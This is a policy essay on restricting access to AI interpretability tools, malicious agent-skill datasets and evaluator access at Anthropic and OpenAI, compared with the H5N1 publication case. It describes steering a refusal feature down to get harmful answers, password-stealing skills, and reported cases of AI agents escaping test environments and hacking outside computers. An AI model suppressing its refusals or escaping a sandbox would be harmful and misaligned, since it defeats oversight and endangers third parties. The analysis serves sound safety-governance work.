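Ember's customers worked with features, the patterns spread across many neurons. To find them, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

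$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. "Sparse" means that almost every $f_i$ is zero for any given input. In a standard SAE, the network computes each strength as

$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

which is the formula for a probe with negative scores set to zero. An SAE is therefore a large collection of detectors. It is also a collection of steering vectors, because each $d_i$ can serve as one.

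Goodfire demonstrated both uses. Its classifier for the tone of financial text used just three features, one of which responded to "gradual improvement", and was right 75% of the time. Goodfire also made a model harder to jailbreak (to trick into answering requests it should refuse) by turning up the model's refusal feature when the software detected a pattern typical of jailbreaks. Customers could describe the change they wanted in a few words, and a function called Auto Steer chose which features to adjust and by how much.

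Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered customers' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could email the company, which decided on each request itself. Its safety page lists no criteria for these decisions.

Goodfire does not list refusal among the categories it removed, and it could hardly have removed refusal without losing its own defence against jailbreaks. But a customer who can turn a feature up can normally turn it down by giving it a negative value. Unless Goodfire blocked negative values for the refusal feature, only the text filters prevented customers from using Ember to get harmful answers.

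Removing features also hindered defenders. Someone building a detector for dangerous content would want the features that Ember hid, so it was important that they could request them.

### The autoencoders behind Ember

On 10 January 2025, Goodfire published the SAEs for both models on Hugging Face. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes them as the ones that power Ember. Goodfire had promised this release when it launched Ember, so it had never planned to keep the SAEs behind the service's filters.

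The smaller model's SAE covers layer 19, and the larger model's covers layer 50. On average, 91 features are active at once in the smaller model's SAE and 121 in the larger one's. To test how well the SAEs worked for steering, Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered answers from 0 to 10 on whether they showed the intended behaviour, such as talking like a pirate or sounding anxious, and still addressed the task. Under the original proposal, a tool tested for steering would go only to partners.

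The announcement does not mention removing any features from the published files. If the files contain the features hidden in Ember, anyone who downloads them along with the Llama weights can use those features without Goodfire's permission. Even if Goodfire removed those features, Ember's restrictions could not stop skilled people from steering these models, because the weights are public and they could train another SAE or compute a steering vector from examples.

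They could still stop people who lacked skill or equipment. At two bytes per weight, the larger model takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the graphics card in a home computer can hold. Ember supplied the hardware along with the tool, so its filters applied to many people who had no easy way to run the experiment themselves. (The smaller model needs only about 16 gigabytes, so the filters mattered less there.)

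The filters also kept Goodfire from producing harmful text on its own servers, which a company can reasonably want even if it doesn't stop determined attackers. The filters probably didn't hinder researchers much, because a well-equipped researcher who was refused access to a hidden feature could work with the downloadable models instead.

### CircuitKIT's licence and packaging

Anyone can download CircuitKIT from GitHub without applying for access. Seth and colleagues tried to limit misuse through the licence and their choice of what to include in the package. The licence, written by their company, Lexsi Labs, allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit. It prohibits commercial exploitation and uses that degrade deployed models' safety behaviour.

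The library's developers call it "source-available" because its code is public but its licence bans particular uses, which the usual definition of open source does not allow. The restriction is deliberate, and they describe it as the mechanism that limits the dual-use risk.

| Measure | Whom it can stop | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Licence bans degrading deployed models' safety | Companies and universities that check licences | Use by anyone who ignores the licence |
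| No altered models in the package | People who could run a modified model but not make one | Users can alter a model and export it |
| No harmful prompts in the package, as its developers describe it | Very few people | Users can supply their own examples |
| Steering, editing and fine-tuning modules load only on request | People who would have used them by accident | Anyone who reads the documentation can load them |

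The last measure, requiring a separate import, is weaker than it sounds. Seth and colleagues note that users can also run steering with a single command from CircuitKIT's command-line interface. Pruning and exporting are ordinary functions of the library's main workflow. A separate import makes the code's purpose clearer, which helps someone reviewing a colleague's work, but it does not check who the user is or what they intend to do.

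Leaving altered models out of a release probably does the most good, since most people who use models with weakened refusals seem to download them ready-made. However, thousands of these models were already available, so this mainly avoids adding to the supply.

The licence gives Lexsi Labs grounds to object if a company builds a product that strips safeguards from models. It may also deter some defenders. A business that wants to audit its own chatbot might need a lawyer to decide whether the licence permits the audit or prohibits it as commercial use. Lexsi Labs offers commercial licences separately, so the restriction on business use protects its income as well as the public.

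People who don't want to accept the licence can do the same work with other software. Seth and colleagues say that NNsight and another library, TransformerLens, can handle all three stages: finding a circuit, testing it and intervening. CircuitKIT is built on TransformerLens, and its modules for pruning and editing facts use methods that other researchers had already published. It saves users from writing code to connect several separate projects, so the licence withholds only that convenience, and only from people who obey it.

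The library's technical limits may restrict intervention more than its safety measures do. It can search for circuits in more than two hundred model architectures, but its intervention modules need a description of where each model's weights are stored. The developers have supplied complete descriptions for only a few model families, though these include Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which are among the most popular open-weight models.

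### Public scanners and restricted malware

In 2026, several research teams published part of their material and made the rest available on request. The clearest example concerns coding agents, which are language models that write and run software for a user. People extend these agents with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that run with the user's permissions, so a skill labelled as a calculator can steal passwords.

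Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills from two public registries. An automated scan flagged 4,287 of them. The team ran these in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. After two researchers reviewed those by hand, the team confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them from a single publisher.

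The team published its labels, scanning rules, testing software and analysis scripts. The malicious skills themselves are available only on request. An applicant must

- have an institutional affiliation and a verifiable academic or industry security email address;
- briefly describe the intended research;
- promise not to redistribute the files;
- acknowledge how far the registries have got in removing the skills.

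The researchers review each request themselves and send successful applicants a link that expires. They say they don't want their dataset to become a way to distribute malware.

This resembles a public tier for detection and a research tier for dangerous material, but the public scanner weakens the restriction because anyone can run it on the current registries to look for other malicious skills. The registries are also growing quickly, and when Liu and colleagues checked again later in 2026, they found about 12.6 times as many skills as in January. A malware author could also test a new skill against the published rules before uploading it, which is a problem with any public detector.

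Still, the restriction leaves attackers with more work than an open archive would. Liu and colleagues could confirm only 157 of the 4,287 flagged skills (3.7%) as malicious, so anyone who wanted working examples would have to run and inspect many candidates. They call the 157 a lower bound, because 93.2% of a sample of the unconfirmed candidates contained dormant triggers, which activate only under certain conditions. Restricting the researchers' copies would have achieved almost nothing if the registries had left the malicious skills up, but the registries removed or delisted all 157 after the team reported them.

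Restricting access to the old malware samples is likely to hinder few defenders, because a registry can screen new skills with the public scanner alone. It is most likely to affect independent researchers who want to test a competing detector but have no institution behind them.

### Restricting prompts that are already public

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides 1,554 requests for malicious code to test whether models refuse them. Young and Moody narrowed the 17,175 prompts in four public collections to 3,133. Five language models then classified each prompt as a request for working code or only for knowledge, and the final bank contains those that the majority classified as requests for code.

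Under the release plan, the software and labels are public, but the prompt text is available only on request, to "bona fide researchers". Permitted uses include studying how models represent refusal, so the prompt bank is relevant to circuit-localisation tools, which need examples of requests that a model refuses.

This restriction would probably prevent almost no misuse, because every prompt comes from a collection that was already public, and someone who wants malware can ask for it in their own words. In the break-even calculation, nearly all would-be misusers have a substitute, so even a small loss to defenders would outweigh the restriction's benefit.

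That loss may be small. Young and Moody point out that researchers can rebuild a separate comparison set of 388 prompts from its public source using the published labels. The same approach would probably recover much of the main bank, though it would take some time, both for researchers and for people with harmful intentions.

Restricting the text may also help with removal requests. Two of the four original collections had no explicit licence, so Young and Moody promise to remove text within thirty days if its authors object. Knowing who has a copy would help them pass on such a request. This is a reason to keep a list of recipients, but it would apply equally to harmless text.

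### Keeping test answers secret

In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) restricted part of their release to protect a test. They did not claim that the restricted files were dangerous. Their memory system for coding agents records exactly which values and logic an earlier check relied on, so when the software changes, the agent can work out which of its earlier conclusions no longer hold.

The researchers tested it on small artificial software projects, which they called worlds. Each world had 96 behaviours, and the researchers knew which ones a later change had affected. If they had posted the worlds and answers online, AI companies might have collected them as training data, and later models could have recalled the answers instead of working them out.

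They therefore published the design of the generator, the test procedure, the analysis code and a record of the study. Other researchers must give the corresponding author a reason for wanting the worlds and answers. Each approved copy contains a different canary string, a distinctive piece of text with no other use. If the string turns up on a website or in a model's output, it identifies the copy that leaked.

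A canary can't prevent a leak, and someone who leaks a file deliberately can find and delete the string. Canaries work better against carelessness, such as a student uploading the archive to a public folder. A laboratory could similarly mark restricted probes or steering vectors by making tiny changes to the numbers in each approved copy, but two recipients who compared their copies would notice the differences.

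The study also illustrates how restricting files can hide problems from outside reviewers. Hsu and colleagues found and reported that compiled files left in their test folders revealed an older version of the software. Two of the 42 test sessions relied on these files and scored 0.694 and 0.718 out of 1 because the old version was misleading. A reader with only the public material could not have found this.

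### Open tools and restricted data

These releases show a different division from the one in the original proposal.

| Release | Open | Restricted | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | Most features, for reading and steering | Features tied to harmful content | Goodfire |
| Ember's SAEs | Files for two Llama models | No restriction announced | Nobody |
| CircuitKIT | All the code, including intervention modules | Some uses, through the licence | Users, by accepting the terms |
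| Malicious skills | Scanner, labels and scripts | The skills themselves | Liu and colleagues |
| Malicious-code prompts | Software and labels | Text of the prompts | Young and Moody |
| Coding-agent memory | Design, procedure and results | Test worlds and answers | The corresponding author |

The proposal sorts tools by function and treats intervention as the most sensitive. In practice, developers have published intervention tools and restricted particular content. Anthropic's public circuit-tracing library, for example, lets users change a model's features and see how the output changes.

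There is good reason to restrict the 157 confirmed examples of malware rather than the general steering function. A programmer can rewrite the function fairly easily, but collecting the examples takes a lot of work. Restricting the function would also burden everyone who uses it for harmless behaviours, whereas restricting the examples affects only people who study malware.

But the pattern may also reflect which models the tools were for. Both of Ember's models have public weights, and CircuitKIT runs on models that users can download. Restricting intervention on such models achieves little, which would explain why developers rarely try. The three tiers have the best chance of working when a company gives outsiders controlled access to the internals of a hosted model, and these cases provide almost no evidence about that situation.

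In every release that required an application, the people who made the material also judged the applications. This is convenient for a small team, which knows the material best and has no money for a review board, but access then depends on someone continuing to answer email. Liu's and Hsu's teams put their public files in Zenodo, a permanent research archive, but a researcher who needs the restricted files in ten years may find that the people who approved applications have changed jobs.

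No one seems to have published measurements of how well any of these restrictions work. The three papers could hardly have included any, because they set out the terms of access before anyone had much time to apply. The people in charge of access could easily start recording the number of applications, refusals and abandoned requests, along with the waiting time. These records would give a rough idea of how many defenders a restriction turns away, although they would miss researchers who saw the form and never applied.

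Measuring how much misuse a restriction prevents is much harder, because neither the people it deters nor those who find a substitute leave a record, so an observer can't tell them apart.

Leaks are easier to study, at least where each copy carries its own marker. If a team sent out 100 marked copies and each had an independent 3% chance of leaking, the probability of seeing no leaks would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. A team that has seen none could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 3%. With ten copies, it could rule out only rates above about 26%. Both figures assume that the team would notice a leak, which it probably wouldn't if the recipient had passed the file on privately.

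## Who is admitted as a partner, and on what terms?

AI companies give their deepest outside access to the organisations that evaluate their models and check their safety claims. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced programmes that bring some evaluators into the companies' offices. These programmes are the closest thing so far to the proposed partner tier, because a few named organisations work under agreement on models that other outsiders can't use.

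### What partners receive

A customer gets the finished model with its safeguards on. A partner may also get unreleased models, as well as checkpoints, which are copies saved during training and can show when a behaviour first appeared. Some partners can see internal monitoring records, including actions by the company's models that its monitors flagged as suspicious.

The most sensitive item is a model with its safeguards off. The company can supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, or it can switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Evaluators want this access because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Suppose an ordinary model answers 3 of 100 hazardous questions correctly. An evaluator can't tell from that score whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it. If the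 helpful-only version answers 60 correctly, the model has the knowledge and its safeguards are blocking most of it. If that version also answers only 3, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

Companies shared some of this before 2026. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Government testers have had early access too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, before release and attacked it afterwards. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker. After further work, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time and could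 have let an intruder control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI chose which success to publicise, but this one is a good example of a fault that took specialists time to find.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators partner access to the information, and they publish their evidence and conclusions. It wants evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models, to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on that company financially or operationally.

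Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the programme's three levels. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without permission, but Anthropic can require redactions. The third level adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights. Only METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has this access so far.

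Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. These include

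- customer data;
- legally privileged information;
- details of model architecture.

Reuters says the same three were entirely off limits to METR. Both accounts may be right, since someone working inside a company will come across things they were not supposed to see. METR can publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and dispute the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself. Readers then at least know that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters.

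These terms may partly result from bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions.

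METR had already shown that it would publish unfavourable findings. After reviewing what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated AI research, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic relied. Anthropic later gave METR more access. This is better evidence of independence than a promise in a contract, though one case doesn't prove that every evaluator can criticise a company safely.

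The amount of material is a harder problem. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, replies that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services, but earlier experience supports his point. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

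### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with its own subject. The blogger Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | Main limit |
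|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Covers one run |
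| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

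A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was down for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps unverified claims out of the reports, but asking for confirmation also alerts OpenAI to what its employees have said, and engineers who know this may say less.

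METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The two have agreed in principle that METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled the scope of that second assessment.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it can publish results only about released models, which outsiders can partly test themselves. Its findings on internal models, for which the public depends entirely on Transluce, will go to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee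 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire's assignment is the closest to the tools in the original proposal. The company once sold access to the internals of open-weight models through its Ember service. Its researchers will now use its platform to analyse OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and help debug unwanted behaviour. If this works, OpenAI could catch faults during training, when they are probably easier to correct.

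If OpenAI adjusts training whenever a Goodfire probe flags a problem, the probe may stop working while the problem remains. OpenAI would therefore also need a second detector that is not used in training. An assessor that helps with debugging is poorly suited to provide that detector, because it would be checking its own work.

### The gap between the pledge and the programme

Critics objected mainly to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx wants unrestricted interviews because employees can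 tell assessors what they have overlooked. An approved list is least useful for this, since OpenAI can only choose people who know about the problems it already has in mind.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, according to Zvi. OpenAI dismissed them, reportedly for sharing information with outside collaborators, so they have both inside knowledge and a grievance. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

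OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

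That may well be true, but an assessor with deep access to one training run can still know nothing about the rest of the company. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Zvi, who welcomes the programme, points out that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is much of the reason for having an assessor inside the company.

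### Three levels of evaluator access

A common scale makes it easier to judge how deep such access is. Charnock and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
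| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of internals, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations and gradients | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

For training data, minimal information would include a list of the topics the developer excluded. Substantial information would add the share of dual-use material. At the comprehensive level, the developer would explain how it selected the data and let the evaluator run controlled searches of it. Charnock and colleagues treat time separately, and argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious faults. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

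More of one kind of access doesn't make up for less of another. An evaluator who can only send prompts will struggle to find a hidden backdoor, even if they can read the whole training set, because the trigger could be almost anything.

METR has close to AL3 access to information at Anthropic. It is less clear how far its researchers can work with the models' internals, and the ban on sharing architectural details limits that work. Even raw activations would reveal part of the architecture, because their length is an architectural detail. Anthropic would have to relax the rule or run such experiments on its own servers and return only the results. SecureBio's review of a chapter barely fits on the AL scale, which grades model testing rather than document review.

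OpenAI's assessors have different levels of access. Transluce will have black-box access, sending prompts and reading answers and reasoning, but it will also have substantial information and about 30 working days. Apollo also gets much more information than AL1 requires, and over four times as long as the code's minimum. Judging by the published terms, METR's access to checkpoints is black-box too. Goodfire, which analyses the models' internals, seems to have the deepest model access of the four, and is the only one whose findings are mainly for OpenAI.

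The scale measures how much an evaluator can learn, not how much harm the access could do. Charnock and colleagues list helpful-only models and disabled classifiers under black-box access because the evaluator only sends prompts and reads outputs. But a criminal would much rather have this kind of access than a full set of activations from a model that refuses to help. A company that used these levels to decide how carefully to vet partners would therefore do the least vetting for the most dangerous access on the list.

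### Are partners safe hands?

A partner could misuse its access or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues also mention that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. They suggest controls such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what a task requires, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

METR (2026) describes strict security of its own. Only approved applications run on its computers, some sensitive files can be decrypted only on authorised machines, and its system escalates any security alert that remains unresolved for twelve hours. Even so, METR disclosed two incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The stolen key gave the thieves little that they could not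 have bought, but a key to a helpful-only model would have given them access they could not buy. As companies entrust more to evaluators, more capable thieves will target them.

The worst incidents so far involved neither theft nor bad intentions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs with classifiers off, and the AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, so at most about 16% of the runs included one. These runs are weak evidence about ordinary use, where the classifiers are on, but they matter a great deal for a partner tier, whose members ask for them to be off.

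Models from Meta and Google also committed breaches in tests run by Irregular, an AI testing firm. Earlier ITPro coverage, linked in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations involving Irregular. A single supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once, and this becomes more likely as more of the industry relies on the same few trusted partners.

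Such failures are rare per test. American Banker reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity tests of its models and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which a model had escaped and hacked into another company's computers. But companies run many tests, and if failures were independent and continued at the same rate, another 141,006 tests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one more.

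Checking identities and purposes would have prevented none of this, because the testers were who they claimed to be and did what they had promised. Hosting a model also gives less protection when the model is an agent with tools. The operator can close an account and keep the weights, but it can't undo a break-in at an outside company. The terms for a partner that tests agents therefore need to cover the test environment as well as the people. Someone who didn't build the environment should confirm that it has no route to the internet before anyone turns off the safeguards, and someone needs the authority to stop a run if the agent gets out.

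Partners are not obviously more careless than developers, since agents also escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders have also found weaknesses in developers' own precautions that would have been left for someone else to find if partners had been excluded. In two three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff, joined at OpenAI by a colleague from Redwood Research, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

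### Who chooses the partners, and who pays them?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern for independence. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but they also give OpenAI a way to exclude an awkward critic. Transluce can appeal disagreements over access, redactions and other terms to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, but organisations that OpenAI never invited cannot use this process.

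Money can also influence partners. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire might still sell to OpenAI later, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

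Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture involves the largest sums. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. If much of Anthropic's share went to Faculty, that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers trusting the models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

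Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its permission to evaluate. One that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and its staff will know this as they write. If every developer paid into a common fund and an independent body used it to assign evaluators, evaluators would depend less on each company for money and access. But companies would lose their say over who sees their secrets, so few are likely to volunteer.

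State law could force some of these changes. Both companies now admit evaluators under pledges, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. An audit law such as Illinois SB 315 would replace a pledge with a legal duty, so a company could not end the arrangement after a bad report. It could still choose a lenient auditor unless the law also controlled who may do the work. To address that problem, California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them.

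Enrolment might deter a careless or dishonest auditor, but it would not give a good one access to any material. If a law requires an audit without specifying the access, a developer could give the auditor only a stack of documents and a week to read them, which is less access than AL1.

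## What does biology show about tiered access?

Biologists had to decide who should see dangerous findings long before AI developers did. In December 2011, the US government proposed publishing two bird-flu studies without their methods and giving the missing details only to people who needed them. This is biology's closest precedent for a research tier, but the plan failed within four months.

### The bird-flu papers

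H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it died. In 2011 two teams made modified versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

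Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread this way between mammals. Health authorities could use the results to watch wild viruses for similar mutations, but someone else might use them to start a pandemic. The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, which unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board judged the possible harm to be unusually large, so this should have been one of the easier restrictions to justify.

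The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) collects the official statements, including a government promise to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need. The advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was not binding. According to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals agreed to consider leaving out data only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full results.

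Nobody found a way to restrict the details to people who qualified for access. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 participants, some from countries where the virus was circulating. They discussed who would run an access system, who would qualify, how to send the details securely and whether anyone could keep them confidential. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because health officials needed the information urgently and an access system would take too long to build. Some also pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. In the break-even calculation, this means that the people most able to misuse the papers already had a substitute.

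Export law added to the problems, because restricting the details made them harder to read even for the people meant to receive them. US controls exempt basic research only if the researchers share it openly, and both teams lost that exemption when they agreed to limit distribution, as WUTC's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains. When the board met again in March, its foreign experts needed American and Dutch export licences to read the revised papers. They could see the papers only in printed form and had to hand the copies back.

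These controls cover only technologies on a government list, so a restricted circuit map would not automatically need a licence. Still, before admitting foreign researchers to a research tier, a laboratory should check whether restricting a result changes its legal status.

Restricting results also risked losing countries' cooperation. Under a WHO agreement adopted in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the resulting research. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted that countries supplying samples might see restricted results as a breach of that bargain and become less willing to send more.

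### Why the board reversed its advice

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority no longer thought that the papers would enable misuse in the near term. One of the researchers had explained that the modified virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when the team put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The minority thought that Fouchier's data could still help someone cause harm soon, and that flu monitoring systems were too weak to make much use of it.

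The lack of a system for selective sharing also influenced the vote. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said legal and security obstacles made selective sharing impossible. The NSABB report gives a milder account, in which officials had not yet found a system but were still looking. In either case, the board could no longer count on selective sharing, the middle option it had assumed in its first recommendation.

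The board did not state how much weight it gave each of its reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from a lower estimate of the risk and how much from the lack of a research tier. The H5N1 case is good evidence that a tier has to exist before anyone needs it, but weaker evidence that a working tier would have kept the details restricted.

The US health secretary accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence to submit his paper.

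### Judging the rare dangerous paper

The board recommended publication but also urged the government to build a secure channel for future cases. Journals disagreed about whether to use one. *Nature*'s editors announced that they would no longer consider removing key details or limiting access to chosen recipients, while the editor of *Science* supported an international system for people with a need to know.

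Such cases are rare, so it is hard to keep the necessary skills and systems ready. Harris (2016), an arms-control researcher at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that the government had sent the advisory board only six manuscripts in more than a decade. She also cited a 2011 survey in which just 11 of 127 journal editors had experience reviewing papers for biosecurity risks. She added that the people expected to spot such risks usually have an interest in publication. Researchers need results for their careers, and the agency that funded and staffed the board also paid for much of the research.

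Journals acting on their own had mixed success in restricting dangerous information. One rejected a paper on how smallpox could evade diagnostic tests, but the author published it elsewhere. In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two articles on a new type of botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence because existing treatments did not work against the toxin. The authors agreed to the omission, and the journal had to withhold only one well-defined item.

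Later in 2012 the NSABB proposed four features that might justify restricting a flu study:

- it produces a strain that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily;
- the harm could come soon;
- countermeasures are missing, scarce or weak;
- misuse would require little further information and only readily available skill and materials.

A study does not need to have all four, and the board thought that one could be decisive if the danger were great enough. The last two apply well to AI safety tools. An edited model that runs without further work needs more protection than a method that only an expert can apply. A weakness in a model's refusals might also justify a restriction that lasts until the developer fixes it.

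### Genetic records on application

A research tier for information can work when an institution builds it in advance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run one since 2007 in its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds data from studies of how people's genes relate to their health. Anyone can read a description of each study. Researchers who want individual participants' records apply through an institution, and an NIH committee decides whether the proposed use fits the participants' consent. That question is narrower and easier to judge than whether an applicant might cause harm.

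Summaries of restricted data can reveal more than their publisher expects. In 2008 a team led by Nils Homer showed that someone who already had a person's genetic profile could use a study's summary statistics to work out whether that person had taken part. NIH promptly began requiring researchers to apply for access to such statistics, and made most of them public again ten years later. A laboratory that restricts a circuit map but publishes a summary should test what an outsider could reconstruct from the summary.

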